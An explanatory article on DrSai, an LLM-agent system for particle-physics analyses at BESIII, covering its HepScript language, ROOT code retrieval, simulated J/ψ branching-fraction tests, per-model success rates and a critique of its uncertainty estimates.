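### From a peak to a number

The plot for the example decay shows the combined mass of the electron and positron, with a peak at the J/ψ mass. The Coder then sets up a fit, taking the shape of the peak from the simulated signal and blurring it slightly in case the real detector is less precise than the simulated one. A smooth polynomial curve describes the background. The software starts the fit from several random points because a single attempt can settle on a poor solution.

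The signal count from the fit goes into the usual formula for a branching fraction. The Calculator's instructions contain Python code in which the developers marked this formula as fixed, so the model supplies only the numbers and can't invent a new formula. However, any mistake the developers made enters every analysis. The code appears to miscalculate the uncertainty on the efficiency, using 1/√N for N simulated events. For the code's sample values, 5,000 events and an efficiency ε of 27.74 percent, this gives 1.4 percent. The standard formula, √((1 − ε)/(εN)), gives 2.3 percent.

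The sample code also includes systematic uncertainties of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 percent, which combine to 2.7 percent. All ten results in the team's main test have the same 2.7 percent systematic uncertainty, to within rounding, even though the J/ψ leaves two tracks in some of these decays and six in others. The uncertainty would normally grow with the number of tracks, so DrSai may have reused the sample values instead of working them out for each decay.

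He et al. say that DrSai does not yet estimate every uncertainty a published result needs. It omits uncertainties from the choice of fit, imperfect simulation and any bias in the selection. It also omits backgrounds that peak under the signal. A physicist would still have to do this work, which can require a separate study for some uncertainties.

When a step fails, DrSai can retry it up to nine times, using the error message to correct itself. This counters the build-up of errors over the twelve steps. If each attempt at a step had a 70 percent chance of working, the whole chain would succeed in only 1.4 percent of runs without retries (0.7¹²). With up to nine retries per step, it would almost always succeed if the attempts were independent. In practice they aren't, because a model that misunderstands a tool tends to repeat the same error.

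Retries also help only with failures that the system can detect. It can easily detect a crash or a missing setting, but it can't as easily detect a fit that runs without errors and gives the wrong number. The Reflector is meant to catch bad results, but it has no tools for checking the data itself. Its instructions are to compare the wording of the task with the wording of the conclusion and state whether the result "meets" the requirements.

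### HepScript, a language for whole analyses

A card covers one step. To describe an entire analysis in a form that both people and language models can use, the team developed HepScript, a domain-specific language, meaning a small programming language for one kind of task. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented it in May in the paper *HepScript*. The language uses the grammar of Ruby, a general programming language that is fairly easy to read.

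A HepScript file has five parts: the data, a basic selection, a refined selection, plots and statistical analysis. The published example, for a ψ(2S) decaying to Λ, Σ̄⁰ and ω, is fewer than 150 lines long. It first specifies the real and simulated data and requests 100,000 simulated signal events. The basic selection requires at least three positive and three negative tracks, identifies the protons, and builds each Λ from a proton and a pion. Later lines define the mass range for the ω, draw a histogram, and fit a peak on a smooth background. A physicist can read the file without knowing how BOSS carries it out.

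A separate program, the processor, translates the script into working code. The first two parts become C++ for BOSS, and the other three become code for ROOT, the open-source package that particle physicists use for plots and fits. The processor uses templates for code that hardly changes, hand-written translation rules for code that varies more, and a language model only for code that depends heavily on the particular analysis.

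One such part is deciding which particles belong together. Suppose an event has four photons, two from a π⁰ and two from an η. There are six ways to choose the pair that came from the π⁰. The language model writes code that calculates

(M₁ − m_π⁰)² + (M₂ − m_η)²

for each choice, where M₁ and M₂ are the combined masses of the two pairs and the other terms are the known particle masses. The code keeps the choice with the smallest total. If one choice gives 130 and 560 MeV, for example, it easily beats another that gives 150 and 500, because the true masses are about 135 and 548.

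### Turning published papers into scripts

Jiao and colleagues based the HepScript language on 20 published BESIII papers. They asked a language model to write out each analysis as a sequence of steps, looked for recurring operations, such as "select photon", and turned these into commands. Physicists revised the results in each round.

To test whether a model could write HepScript by itself, the team took BESIII's first 50 papers and removed five that used methods the language could not express. They gave the model each remaining paper, a complete example script and a manual. Each script had to pass the processor and compile, and an expert had to judge its physics correct. On the first attempt, 34 of the 72 resulting program packages succeeded with DeepSeek-R1 and 31 of 72 with GLM-4.7. After three rounds of error messages and corrections, about 95 percent succeeded.

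About three-quarters of the initial failures were misuse of the language, such as calling a command that did not exist. The rest were physics mistakes, such as leaving out the fit that makes the energies and momenta add up. This test covered only the first two parts of a script, so it does not show that a model can reliably extract a paper's fits or statistical methods.

Under the team's prompt, the model must skip anything in the paper that HepScript cannot express, without leaving a comment. The script may then run without errors but omit a cut that the original authors considered essential, and the physicist checking it gets no warning. Adding a note at each gap would take almost no effort and make the check much easier.

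The physicist's corrections are central to how the team wants to use HepScript. DrSai searches its collection for scripts of similar analyses and drafts a new one, which the physicist reviews and changes where necessary. Once the analysis has worked, the corrected script joins the collection and can guide later drafts. This part was very preliminary, according to He and colleagues, because they had not yet worked out how to make the system learn reliably from corrections.

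Finding a similar analysis is also difficult, because ordinary search programs compare the meaning of words. A decay with two photons and one with an additional faint photon are described in almost the same words but need different selections. Jiao and colleagues consider a search based on the structure of the decay their top priority.

The team also repeated two published analyses, from preparing the data to drawing the final figures. One was a 2010 BESIII paper on ψ(2S) → π⁺π⁻J/ψ, in which the J/ψ decays to a photon, a proton and an antiproton. People wrote the HepScript for both, and the software generated the rest. The new figures matched the published ones, though Jiao and colleagues stressed that this was a technical check and not a new physics result. HepScript reduced the code people had to write by 93 percent, measured in characters.

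*Designing Domain-Specific Languages for HEP Data Analysis* (Jiao and Liu, 2026), presented at an April workshop, goes through the 2010 analysis again. This time a language model read the 2010 paper and wrote the initial settings file. That is closer to what DrSai is supposed to do, but the result was already known, and the 2010 paper explained how to reach it.

### Looking things up in ROOT

Language models are better with ROOT than with BOSS because ROOT's code is public, but they still make mistakes, such as calling functions that do not exist or combining real ones in ways that fail. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a retrieval system for ROOT that is also part of DrSai.

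Its basis is a map of the software with 49,270 points, such as files and classes (the building blocks of a C++ program), and 167,472 links between them. A link records that one item contains another, depends on it or extends it. When a user asks for a program, a language model rewrites the request as two searches, one for meaning and one for technical terms. The system combines the two ranked lists by giving each item a score of

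1/(60 + rank in the first list) + 1/(60 + rank in the second list).

An item that comes third in both lists scores 0.0317, while one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 0.0307. The formula therefore favours items that rank high in both searches. The system selects up to four of the best items, follows their links to related code, and adds the most useful material to the prompt, along with up to three example programs from ROOT's tutorials.

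It then runs the new program. If the program fails, a second language model checks the error and either requests a direct correction, retrieves more code from the map, or stops if the problem lies in the computing environment. The system allows up to five repairs.

Sun and colleagues tested it on 275 programming tasks. Their main comparison used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. Retrieval raised the share of programs that ran at the first attempt from 58.5 to 76.0 percent, and the success rate after repairs from 90.5 to 96.0 percent. In a simpler setup, the success rate after repairs rose more, from 78.9 to 90.9 percent. With Claude Code, retrieval increased the amount of text used per task by about two-thirds, but the cost per successful program rose by only 1.3 percent, partly because fewer programs needed repair.

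Sun and colleagues tried two ways of repairing 113 programs that had failed at the first attempt. Giving the model only the raw error message fixed 67 of them, while the targeted repair method fixed 88.

These gains may be somewhat smaller in real analyses. The team made the 275 tasks from ROOT tutorials, which also supplied the retrieved examples, so the system could sometimes find an example very close to the answer. The team also counted a program as successful if it ran cleanly and its output showed no signs of failure, without requiring a physicist to approve the result. Sun and colleagues say the programs still need physics validation and review by the collaboration.

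### Three versions in three years

The project began in June 2023, according to Ke Li's *Leveraging Agentic AI for Global and Systematic New Physics Search* (2026). The first version went online on 1 July 2024. It used models based on Meta's Llama 3, with extra training in particle physics, according to Zhengde Zhang's *基于大模型的物理分析智能体和思考* ("Physics analysis agents based on large models, and some thoughts", 2025). It already had a Host, Planner, Coder and Tester, and an agent that let a person interrupt at any time. By January 2025 the team was also using an early form of the cards and templates. The team aimed to rediscover the Zc(3900), a particle of four quarks that BESIII had found years before.

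The twelve-step plan comes from DrSai's second version, which dates from mid-2025. Like the first, this version was built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making several agents work together. Ke Li described it as capable of "very simple analysis with fixed workflow". It was the latest finished version when Global Times reported the new decay modes in April 2026.

The team has changed its version numbers, so plans from different years do not match. A roadmap Liao presented in July 2025 listed five versions of DrSai, with the first preliminary BESIII results planned for the fourth and full automation for the fifth. In the later numbering, the third version is supposed to produce the first results.

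That third version replaces much of the design. Tong Liu (2026), in *Towards automatic discovery*, announced its release for internal testing in July and said that specialised agents no longer seemed necessary in particle physics. The team had moved from AutoGen to a general coding agent, by default Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. Claude Code manages the files, tools and commands, while DeepSeek does the reasoning and writes the code. The physics knowledge is now stored in HepScript and in "skills", which are reusable instructions and tools for particular tasks. The developers can replace a skill or switch to a better language model without rebuilding the system.

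The new version also keeps a note of the analysis in YAML, a simple text format. The physicist or the model can revise the note at any point, and DrSai can use the finished note to write the internal memo that BESIII's reviewers require. In his talk, Liu demonstrated the system by using it to rediscover the Zc(3900), the team's goal for the first version.

DrSai belongs to ScienceOne 100, but its documentation does not name the ScienceOne foundation model as its base. He et al. used Alibaba's Qwen3-max for the Host, Coder and Tester, which need to call tools or choose other agents, and DeepSeek-v3.2 for the other three, though their detailed settings list DeepSeek-v3.1 instead. The Institute of High Energy Physics offers panshi-s1, evidently a ScienceOne model, on its internal AI platform. *AI Platform & Agents for Large Scientific Facilities* (Zhengde Zhang, 2026) lists it there alongside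 DeepSeek V4 and several others. DrSai's users could presumably select it, but the developers chose other models for both the published tests and the current default, so the ScienceOne model may have had no part in any discovery.

### What physicists still do, and what it costs

In May 2026, Ke Li said that a person needed to step in only two or three times per analysis. That count is a poor measure of the work involved, since approving the next step takes seconds, while checking a HepScript draft for a missing cut could take a day. It also excludes the work before and after the run. Physicists choose the question and the data, set the important parameters, and remain responsible for the uncertainties that DrSai cannot estimate. The result must then go through BESIII's usual review.

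In *AI Roadmap at IHEP*, Qi more cautiously described DrSai as autonomous in simple cases and collaborative in complex ones. The team lets the agents carry out only predefined operations, which limits the damage from a bad instruction but makes an unusual analysis harder.

Li estimated that each analysis costs about 100 yuan, or roughly 14 US dollars. By July, Tong Liu put the cost at 10 to 30 yuan for each decay or production channel with DeepSeek V4. Both are small sums for a task that can take a physicist months, but Li's figure covers only the use of the language model, not the computing cluster or the physicists' time.

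The low cost matters most when an analysis has many similar parts. The first real measurement with DrSai, still under way in July, is of the R value, which compares how often electron–positron collisions produce hadrons (particles made of quarks) and muon pairs. The team is measuring more than 30 combinations of hadrons separately at a collision energy of 1.9 GeV. At Liu's rates, 30 combinations would cost 300 to 900 yuan, and several agents can write the code at the same time.

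The team plans to have an expert guide DrSai through one measurement, then have the system apply the same skills and workflow to the others. This could save a lot of repetitive coding, but it would also repeat any mistake in the first measurement across the others. The physicist's checks would therefore be most valuable during the first measurement.

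## The test on simulated J/ψ decays

He and colleagues tested DrSai on simulated collisions. They used a sample the size of BESIII's 2009 ψ(2S) data, about 107.7 million particles, and had DrSai measure the branching fractions of ten J/ψ decays. The sample contained all the known decays mixed together, as real data would, so DrSai had to pick out each of the ten from the rest. The team then compared each result with the branching fraction built into the simulation.

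BESIII physicists call this an input/output check and often run one before they trust a new analysis. It can expose mistakes in the selection, the fit or the arithmetic, but it can't show how the analysis performs where real data differ from the simulation.

### Why the team started from the ψ(2S)

BESIII has about 10 billion J/ψ particles made directly in collisions. Its full ψ(2S) sample contains fewer than a billion more J/ψ particles, each accompanied by two pions. The team chose the smaller source because it avoids an error that affects tests of the "12% rule", the prediction that the ψ(2S) decays into a given set of light particles about 12 percent as often as the J/ψ does.

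The 12 percent is the ratio for decays into an electron and a positron, which also require the charm quark and antiquark to meet and annihilate. *Physics Accomplishments and Future Prospects of the BES Experiments* (2016) gives a ratio of 12.9 ± 1.0 percent for decays into a proton, an antiproton and a π⁰, which agrees with the rule. For decays into a ρ and a pion, the ratio is only 0.24 percent.

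Anyone who wants to explain these failures needs accurate branching fractions. Guo and Yuan (2022), in *Impact of the interference between the resonance and continuum amplitudes*, drew attention to an error that most earlier measurements had not properly taken into account. Physicists routinely subtract the events that electrons and positrons produce directly, without making a J/ψ first. But in quantum mechanics the two routes to the same result also interfere, like overlapping waves, and the subtraction leaves the interference in place. At the J/ψ peak, the total cross-section is

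σ_total = σ_direct + σ_J/ψ + 2√(σ_direct × σ_J/ψ) × sin φ

where φ is the phase between the two routes, which is usually unknown.

The square root makes the last term surprisingly large. For the decay into a Λ and its antiparticle, Guo and Yuan's figures give a direct cross-section of 0.0122 nanobarns and a J/ψ cross-section of about 178. The direct part is less than a hundredth of a percent of the signal, but the interference can shift the result by up to 2√(0.0122/178), or 1.7 percent. That is as large as the total systematic uncertainty BESIII had quoted for this decay. For other decays and parent particles, they estimated shifts from below 1 percent to more than 10 percent. Physicists would need data from at least three energies around the peak to measure φ.

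J/ψ particles from ψ(2S) → π⁺π⁻J/ψ largely avoid the problem. A Λ pair produced directly at the ψ(2S) energy carries the full energy of the collision and comes with no slow pions. Direct production can also add two pions, but the mass of the Λ pair then varies widely and does not peak at the J/ψ mass. He and colleagues suggest that BESIII could eventually remeasure all J/ψ branching fractions this way, which would mean repeating nearly the same analysis many times, a sensible job for an agent. This would correct only the J/ψ side of the 12% ratio, though, because direct decays of the ψ(2S) have their own interference, up to 2.6% for the Λ pair.

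### What went in and what came out

He and colleagues describe the agreement across the ten channels as excellent. For J/ψ → e⁺e⁻, the simulation used a branching fraction of 59.71 × 10⁻³, and DrSai measured (57.73 ± 0.68 ± 1.55) × 10⁻³, where the first error is statistical and the second systematic. The combined error is 1.69 × 10⁻³, which puts the result 1.2 standard errors below the simulated value.

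Physicists have done the same kind of check by hand. Ablikim, Achasov and colleagues (2013), in *Precision Measurements of B[ψ(3686) → π+π− J/ψ] and B[J/ψ → l+l−]*, measured J/ψ decays into electrons and muons in the real 2009 data. They first tested their method on 106 million simulated ψ(2S) decays, almost the same number as in DrSai's test. The table shows their checks next to two of DrSai's results, one from a channel that DrSai's team left out of the main ten.

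| Decay and analyst | Input (×10⁻³) | Measured (×10⁻³) | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J/ψ → e⁺e⁻, DrSai | 59.71 | 57.73 ± 0.68 ± 1.55 | −3.3% | −1.2 |
| J/ψ → e⁺e⁻, physicists | 59.3 | 59.12 ± 0.24 | −0.3% | −0.8 |
| J/ψ → μ⁺μ⁻, physicists | 59.4 | 59.30 ± 0.24 | −0.2% | −0.4 |
| J/ψ → π⁺π⁻η, DrSai (left out) | 0.638 | 0.986 | +55% | +4.6 |

On e⁺e⁻, DrSai's result was about eleven times further from the true value, by percentage, than the physicists' result. The two look almost equally good in the last column because DrSai's error bars are so wide. Those error bars are probably too wide for this test.

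The systematic error of 1.55 mainly covers possible differences between the simulated detector and the real one. In this test, both the sample and the efficiency came from simulation, so those differences should hardly arise. The result is 2.9 standard errors too low when measured against the statistical error alone.

Even the statistical error seems too large. Ablikim and colleagues counted about 719,000 of these e⁺e⁻ decays in the real data, which gives a counting error of roughly 0.1 percent. DrSai's statistical error is 1.2 percent, probably because the Calculator's sample code adds in the uncertainties on the number of ψ(2S) and the share of them that decayed to π⁺π⁻J/ψ. Together, those two uncertainties come to 1.1 percent. In a simulation, neither number has to be estimated, because the people who ran it can look them up.

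The 3.3 percent shortfall is therefore more likely to come from a small bias in the analysis than from chance. He and colleagues suggest that some failed tool calls may have caused it by putting wrong values into the calculation. All ten measurements also use the same number of ψ(2S) and the same share that decay to π⁺π⁻J/ψ, so an error in either would shift all ten by the same percentage.

The physicists' method avoided this risk. From the energy and momentum of the two pions, they calculated the mass of everything else in the event, called the recoil mass. They used the peak at the J/ψ mass to count the J/ψ in the sample, whatever the J/ψ then decayed into. They divided the number of e⁺e⁻ decays by this count, after correcting both for efficiency, so the total number of ψ(2S) cancelled out, as did most of the error from detecting the slow pions. DrSai also uses the pions to select events,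 but it divides by the total number of ψ(2S), so it gets neither cancellation.

A bias of 3 percent would be harmless in many first measurements of a rare decay, where the uncertainty is often much larger. It is more serious for the 12% rule, because DrSai's combined error on e⁺e⁻ is 2.9 percent and the shift that Guo and Yuan calculated for the Λ pair is only 1.7 percent. DrSai could therefore confirm the larger interference effects but would miss many of the smaller ones.

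### Two channels with too many pions

The team left J/ψ → π⁺π⁻π⁰ and J/ψ → π⁺π⁻η out of the ten and reported them separately because each produces a π⁺π⁻ pair that DrSai cannot reliably distinguish from the pair that came from the ψ(2S). Only one of the four possible choices for the ψ(2S) pair is right.

A wrong choice creates a background of real J/ψ decays that have been reconstructed incorrectly, which DrSai's team found difficult to estimate. It also affects the simulated signal that DrSai uses to calculate the efficiency, so the efficiency it divides by may be wrong. The branching fraction for π⁺π⁻η came out more than 50 percent above the true value. That difference was 4.6 standard errors, which implies an uncertainty of about 8 percent, so a physicist who did not already know the true value could not have told from the quoted error that the result was so far off.

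Physicists have usual ways to handle this confusion. The pions from the ψ(2S) are slow because little energy is left after the J/ψ forms. Ablikim and colleagues considered only pions with momentum below 450 MeV/c and, in their e⁺e⁻ and μ⁺μ⁻ samples, kept the pair whose recoil mass was closest to the J/ψ mass. They then simulated the remaining wrong pairs separately to check that they did not form a peak. DrSai's developers could presumably add such rules to the templates, and He and colleagues expect a more advanced version of HepScript, with more human involvement, to help.

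Until then, the restriction rules out many decays. According to the 2013 analysis, roughly 60 percent of J/ψ decays leave four or more charged tracks, and pions are the most common particles among them. The new decay into a proton, an antiproton and two K⁰S that BESIII reported in July 2026 has four charged pions in its final state. An agent that can't handle an extra π⁺π⁻ pair would have to skip many of the final states where new J/ψ decay modes are likely to be found.

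### Planted signals

The team also added signals of decays that are very rare or that the standard theory of particle physics forbids, to test whether DrSai could measure a signal that the usual simulation would contain rarely or not at all. According to a note to the published results, the values for these channels include the added events. They are therefore not nature's branching fractions, and they are not evidence that a forbidden decay occurs.

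These signals were large. An input branching fraction of 2.67 × 10⁻³ corresponds to about 100,000 decays in the sample (107.7 million × 0.347 × 0.00267). The J/ψ decay into a proton, an antiproton and two K⁰S has a branching fraction of 1.60 × 10⁻⁵, so the same sample would contain about 600 of those decays. Only around 17 would remain at the efficiency BESIII had for J/ψ made directly. Recovering 100,000 simulated decays is a fair test of the software, but it is little evidence of whether DrSai can find a signal of 17 events.

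The request also names the decay that DrSai should look for, as in the prompt that Ke Li showed in January. The name determines which particles to select and how many, which removes much of the work of a search. A physicist looking for new modes has to decide which combinations are worth trying, and then whether a small excess is a new decay, a fluctuation or a misidentified known process.

The main test also did not include an empty channel. He and colleagues give the relative difference between output and input for each of the ten channels, which requires dividing by the input, so no input can have been zero. A system that always reported some signal could pass such a test. If it then scanned hundreds of channels in real data, it might report many decays that do not exist.

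A blind test would be fairly easy to arrange. Someone outside the team could plant weak signals in, say, 20 of 200 simulated channels and ask DrSai which ones contained a decay. The score would count both missed signals and false detections. At Li's estimate of 100 yuan per analysis, the language model would cost about 20,000 yuan, or 2,800 dollars. This test would much more closely resemble what Global Times reported DrSai had done.

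### The errors DrSai leaves out

DrSai's systematic uncertainty covers the reconstruction of charged tracks, the identification of particles, the number of ψ(2S) and the values it takes from earlier measurements. Ablikim and colleagues worked through a longer list for the same decay, including several sources that DrSai omits:

| Source of uncertainty for J/ψ → e⁺e⁻ | Physicists, 2013 | DrSai |
|---|---|---|
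| Track reconstruction | 0.20% | Included |
| Electron identification | Up to 0.18% | Included |
| Number of ψ(2S) | Cancels | Included |
| Fit method | 0.37% | Left out |
| Range used for fitting or counting | 0.14% | Left out |
| Modelling of light radiated by the electrons | 0.10% | Left out |
| Modelling of the number of tracks | 0.20% | Left out |
| Total, including smaller items | 0.62% | 2.7% |

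DrSai's total is more than four times larger even though it covers fewer sources. For a well-known decay, the larger total may make up for the missing sources, since each is well below 1 percent. But the physicists knew those figures only because they had checked, and in checking they sometimes found a real problem.

In the fit, for example, someone had to notice that the result was bad, work out why and decide how much it mattered. When the 2013 team first fitted the recoil mass of some 20 million J/ψ candidates, the misfit was about 50 per degree of freedom, where a good fit gives about 1. The team had taken the shape of the peak from e⁺e⁻ decays, and found that the recoil mass was slightly sharper for these than for J/ψ decays in general. Blurring the peak to match the data reduced the misfit to about 4. It also changed the measured share of ψ(2S) decaying to π⁺π⁻J/ψ by 0.37 percent, and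 the team took the whole change as an uncertainty.

The missing items are more dangerous for a claim of a new decay mode, because some of them can create the signal. Peaking backgrounds are the most dangerous. In the 2013 muon sample, about 0.09 percent of the events, some 700 out of 771,000, were J/ψ decays into two pions that had been misidentified as muons. That was far too few to spoil the muon measurement. But in a search for an unknown decay, 700 misidentified events would form a peak exactly at the J/ψ mass that would easily pass 5σ, and more data would only strengthen this false peak.

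The choice of fit matters most when the signal is small. A slightly different curve for the background can turn a few dozen background events into signal, or the reverse. Selection bias is a particular risk for an agent that can retry each step nine times, so the developers would need to make sure DrSai retries only when the software fails, not when the result is disappointing.

Faults in the simulation are less likely to produce a false decay, but they can make the measured branching fraction of a real one wrong. The efficiency depends on how the products share the available energy, and for a decay nobody has seen before, physicists must guess this or estimate it from the few events they have. Even for the well-studied ψ(2S) → π⁺π⁻J/ψ, correcting the simulated pion-pair masses to match real data changed the efficiency by 0.35 percent.

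DrSai's developers are aware of the gap. *HepUKE* (Shang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), an October paper that shares several authors with DrSai's, says that current particle physics agents do not estimate the uncertainty caused by the choice of method. Its system has a language model write the same HepScript analysis several times and measures how much the versions differ. It then favours published examples that make the versions agree more closely. In a test on 200 analyses, this raised a score for correct physics, given by another language model, from 62.5 to 65.0, where 100 represents the best choice among the available examples.

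The gain is modest, and agreement between scripts does not measure the uncertainty on a branching fraction, because five scripts can all use the same unsuitable background curve. To find out how much the choice of curve matters, a physicist or a later version of DrSai would have to run the analysis with several reasonable curves and compare the results.

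## Where DrSai fails, and with which language models

The ten branching fractions in DrSai's main test came from completed runs. He and colleagues also measured how often DrSai completes its steps and how much that depends on the language model it uses. They ran ten measurement requests ten times each with eight models, for a total of 800 runs. In each run, a single model ran all six agents, whereas the main test used a mixture of models. DrSai could retry each of its twelve steps up to nine times.

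Five of the requests start from J/ψ particles made directly in collisions, three from the ψ(2S), and two from the ψ(4260), a heavier particle. Each request names a quantity to plot, such as the mass of the J/ψ, the direction of a kaon or how far a muon gets into the detector's outer layers. He and colleagues describe the requests as "validated". If that means DrSai had already handled them during development, the success rates are probably higher than a physicist would get with new requests.

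### What counted as success

A run counted as an overall success if DrSai plotted both the requested quantity and the fit. A run could succeed with a wrong branching fraction, or none at all, because DrSai calculates it in steps 10 and 11, after the second plot. To judge individual steps, the team checked key fields in the agents' messages and the structure of the settings.

This definition of success is loose. For example, one of the ten requests asks for ψ(2S) → π⁺π⁻J/ψ, with the J/ψ decaying to π⁺π⁻π⁰. The team left this decay out of its main physics test because of the extra pion pair, but a benchmark run on it counts as a success as long as both plots appear.

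He and colleagues also give a stricter definition, which requires a run to complete the whole sequence of steps, but they used the two plots to compare the models. For 90 successes in 100 runs, their formula gives an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The formula treats all the runs as independent, but they came from only ten different requests, so the uncertainty about how DrSai would do on a new request is larger.

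### Success rates and retries

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest overall success rate. The models differed as much in how they failed as in how often:

| Language model | Result in DrSai | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Highest success rate and highest cost | Occasional lapses in short, structured outputs |
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-v3.2, GLM-4.7 | Near-perfect on most steps | Wrong agent or tool, usually fixed by a retry |
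| DeepSeek-v4-flash, Qwen3.6-plus | Newer, but not consistently better | Invented details or ignored format rules |
| GPT-4o | Stuck on some steps even after nine retries | Right tool, invalid settings |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Gained least from retries | No tool call |

*Dr.Sai*, a conference abstract from May by Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), reports an overall success rate of more than 90 percent for "multiple simple analysis chains". It does not name the model or define success. If that rate refers to the two plots, each of the nine steps up to the second plot would have to succeed about 98.8 percent of the time, after retries, to reach 90 percent overall.

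When DrSai had few retries, most failures occurred at four steps: writing the cards for the computing jobs, the plot and the fit, and writing the code for the branching fraction. Each requires a model to write something new. For the job card, the Host often called the Tester, which runs cards, instead of the Coder, which writes them. For the plot and fit cards, the models often chose the wrong variable from several plausible ones in the output file. The branching fraction code is one of the hardest steps because it has no card to simplify it and so depends on how well the model writes Python. The overall success rate does not include this step.

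The team compared limits of one, five and nine retries, and the difficult steps succeeded substantially more often with the higher limits. Most tool calls worked the first time. When one failed, the model could usually use the error message to correct it within a few attempts.

He and colleagues tested five models, then added three while a journal was reviewing the paper, and some of the older text no longer fits the newer results. In the older passages, Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7 are near-perfect on almost every step at the first attempt, but in a later passage all the models frequently make errors on the job card. The later account is more believable because near-perfect models would have had little room to improve with retries. The main text also names GLM-5.2 instead of GLM-4.7 among the three near-perfect models.

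### Why DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o got stuck

To use a tool, a model has to write a message in a fixed format that names the tool and gives a value for each required setting. Software then reads the message and runs the tool. The software can't run the tool from an explanation in ordinary prose, even a correct one.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, often did not start the call. He and colleagues attribute this to how the model handles tools, not to weak reasoning. Retries helped little because the model just reasoned again. It produced up to about 100,000 characters on a single step, while the three best of the original five models typically produced around 10,000.

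When Jiao and colleagues had models turn published papers into HepScript, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as GLM-4.7. The models had to write a script, which the team's software then checked. Inside DrSai, where the model had to call the tools itself, GLM-4.7 was among the best of the original models and DeepSeek-R1 was among the worst. This supports the team's explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 could write a physics analysis when it did not have to operate the software.

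By contrast, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, usually chose the right tool and started the call, but then filled in the settings incorrectly. For example, it left out a required entry in the card for a fit, and DrSai cannot draw the fit without it. GPT-4o often used up all its retries this way and produced the second-largest amount of text.

### Newer models and what they cost

The three models added during the review, DeepSeek-v4-flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-plus, all have special training in tool use, but success did not rise steadily with a model's general ability. He and colleagues suggest that the newer models may reason too much about short tasks with strict formats, and then invent details or ignore the rules. Running the same model with long and short reasoning would test this directly.

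Results from other fields suggest that long reasoning alone does not explain the problem. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, GLM-5.2 gave badly formatted answers in 181 of 1,490 attempts (12.1 percent). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave none, although all the models ran at their maximum reasoning settings.

*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models produce random samples, shows that the pattern can also change with the task. On tasks based on the real world, a very small Llama model needed a retry in 68.6 percent of calls and GPT-5.4 in none. On text and code tasks, two capable models had the highest retry rates, Mercury-2 (13.6 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10.9 percent). The paper attributes this to quirks in how those models follow formats.

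Retries probably help explain why GLM-5.2 did best in DrSai despite making so many formatting errors elsewhere. If a model had an independent 12 percent chance of a formatting error on each attempt, it would make three in a row in only about 2 of every 1,000 steps. GPT-4o's errors were more damaging because it kept repeating them.

GLM-5.2 was also the most expensive model. DeepSeek-v4-flash used a lot of text but was cheap, and the team described its success rate as "not high". Before these results, the team had written that its best models were also efficient, which fits the original five better than GLM-5.2.

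A cheaper model can be the better buy even if it fails more often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model costs 10 yuan per run and succeeds 60 percent of the time, while another costs 30 yuan and succeeds 95 percent of the time. Each successful run then costs about 17 yuan with the first model and 32 yuan with the second. This comparison assumes that failures are obvious, such as a missing plot. If the cheaper model also produces more plots that look fine but are wrong, the physicist's time will soon cost more than the model.

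DrSai's own software needs little computing power. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, each task took about 32 seconds of processor time, and the program spent most of the remaining time waiting for the model to reply.

### Eight ways to fail

He and colleagues sorted the failures into eight types, which fall into four groups:

| What goes wrong | Failure types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DrSai takes the wrong action | Wrong agent, missing tool call, wrong tool, unnecessary tool call | The Host asks the Tester for a job card, which the Tester cannot write |
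| The output has the wrong form | Badly structured settings, unreadable plan | A fit card lacks a compulsory entry |
| The output does not match the data | Invalid variable | A plot card names a variable that is not in the file |
| DrSai runs out of retries | Exhausted retries | The model repeats an error until it reaches the limit |

Most failures occurred in tool calls, either in starting the call or writing the settings. The models were generally good at picking out the physics details in a request, such as the particles and the collision energy.

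When a step failed several times, the team recorded only the first failure. This helps identify the original cause, because a failed correction can introduce new errors. But running out of retries can never be the first failure on a step, so it is unclear how the team counted that type of failure.

None of the eight types covers physics mistakes, such as choosing a poor background curve, keeping too many false candidates or calculating the wrong efficiency. The benchmark therefore could not have shown that physics errors were the main problem, however common they were. The team's own branching fraction test is better evidence about such errors. In that test, one run that had apparently worked gave a result more than 50 percent too high.

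He and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles to autonomous discovery are now precise tool use and code, and the difficulty of writing down what experts know from experience, rather than logical reasoning. The revised paper limits this conclusion to workflows with fairly fixed steps and tools, which an earlier version did not do. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, because DrSai's plan already fixes the order of the work and so gave the models few chances to reason badly about it.

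### Removing parts of the system

The team tested which parts of DrSai matter by removing them one at a time, with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the language model and up to nine retries per step.

Removing the templates and the program that fills them in had the clearest effect. Success at generating the analysis program fell to 0 percent, and the later steps failed because they had no output to use. The database of particle spellings was also essential, since the rest of the analysis could not go ahead unless DrSai first turned informal names into standard ones.

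Removing the document search improved DrSai's results, even though He and colleagues elsewhere credit the search with making its output more accurate. They suggest the documents mostly repeated information the model could already supply. That would explain why the search did not help, but not why DrSai did better without it. The extra text may have interfered with the model's output, or the difference may be partly chance.

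The documents were mainly HepScript examples for similar decays, and a fixed workflow offers few opportunities to use them. They could be more useful in DrSai's third version, in which a model drafts a new script from earlier analyses. He and colleagues also expect the search to help with more complex selections and with systematic uncertainties, but this test provides no evidence for or against that.

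The team also tried changing the agents' instructions. Translating them from English into Chinese made little difference, but removing several worked examples made the model more likely to invent things.

Most of DrSai's competence in BESIII analysis therefore comes from code that physicists wrote. This is a sensible way to build a reliable system, but a better language model will not help much with decays that the templates don't cover unless it can also write the missing code.

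Language models may still be able to write such code despite the 0 percent result. The team switched off the templates without giving the model another way to work, such as reading the software's documentation and compiling and repairing its program over many attempts. General coding agents work in roughly this way, and the third version of DrSai runs on one.

### What the test leaves open about stronger models

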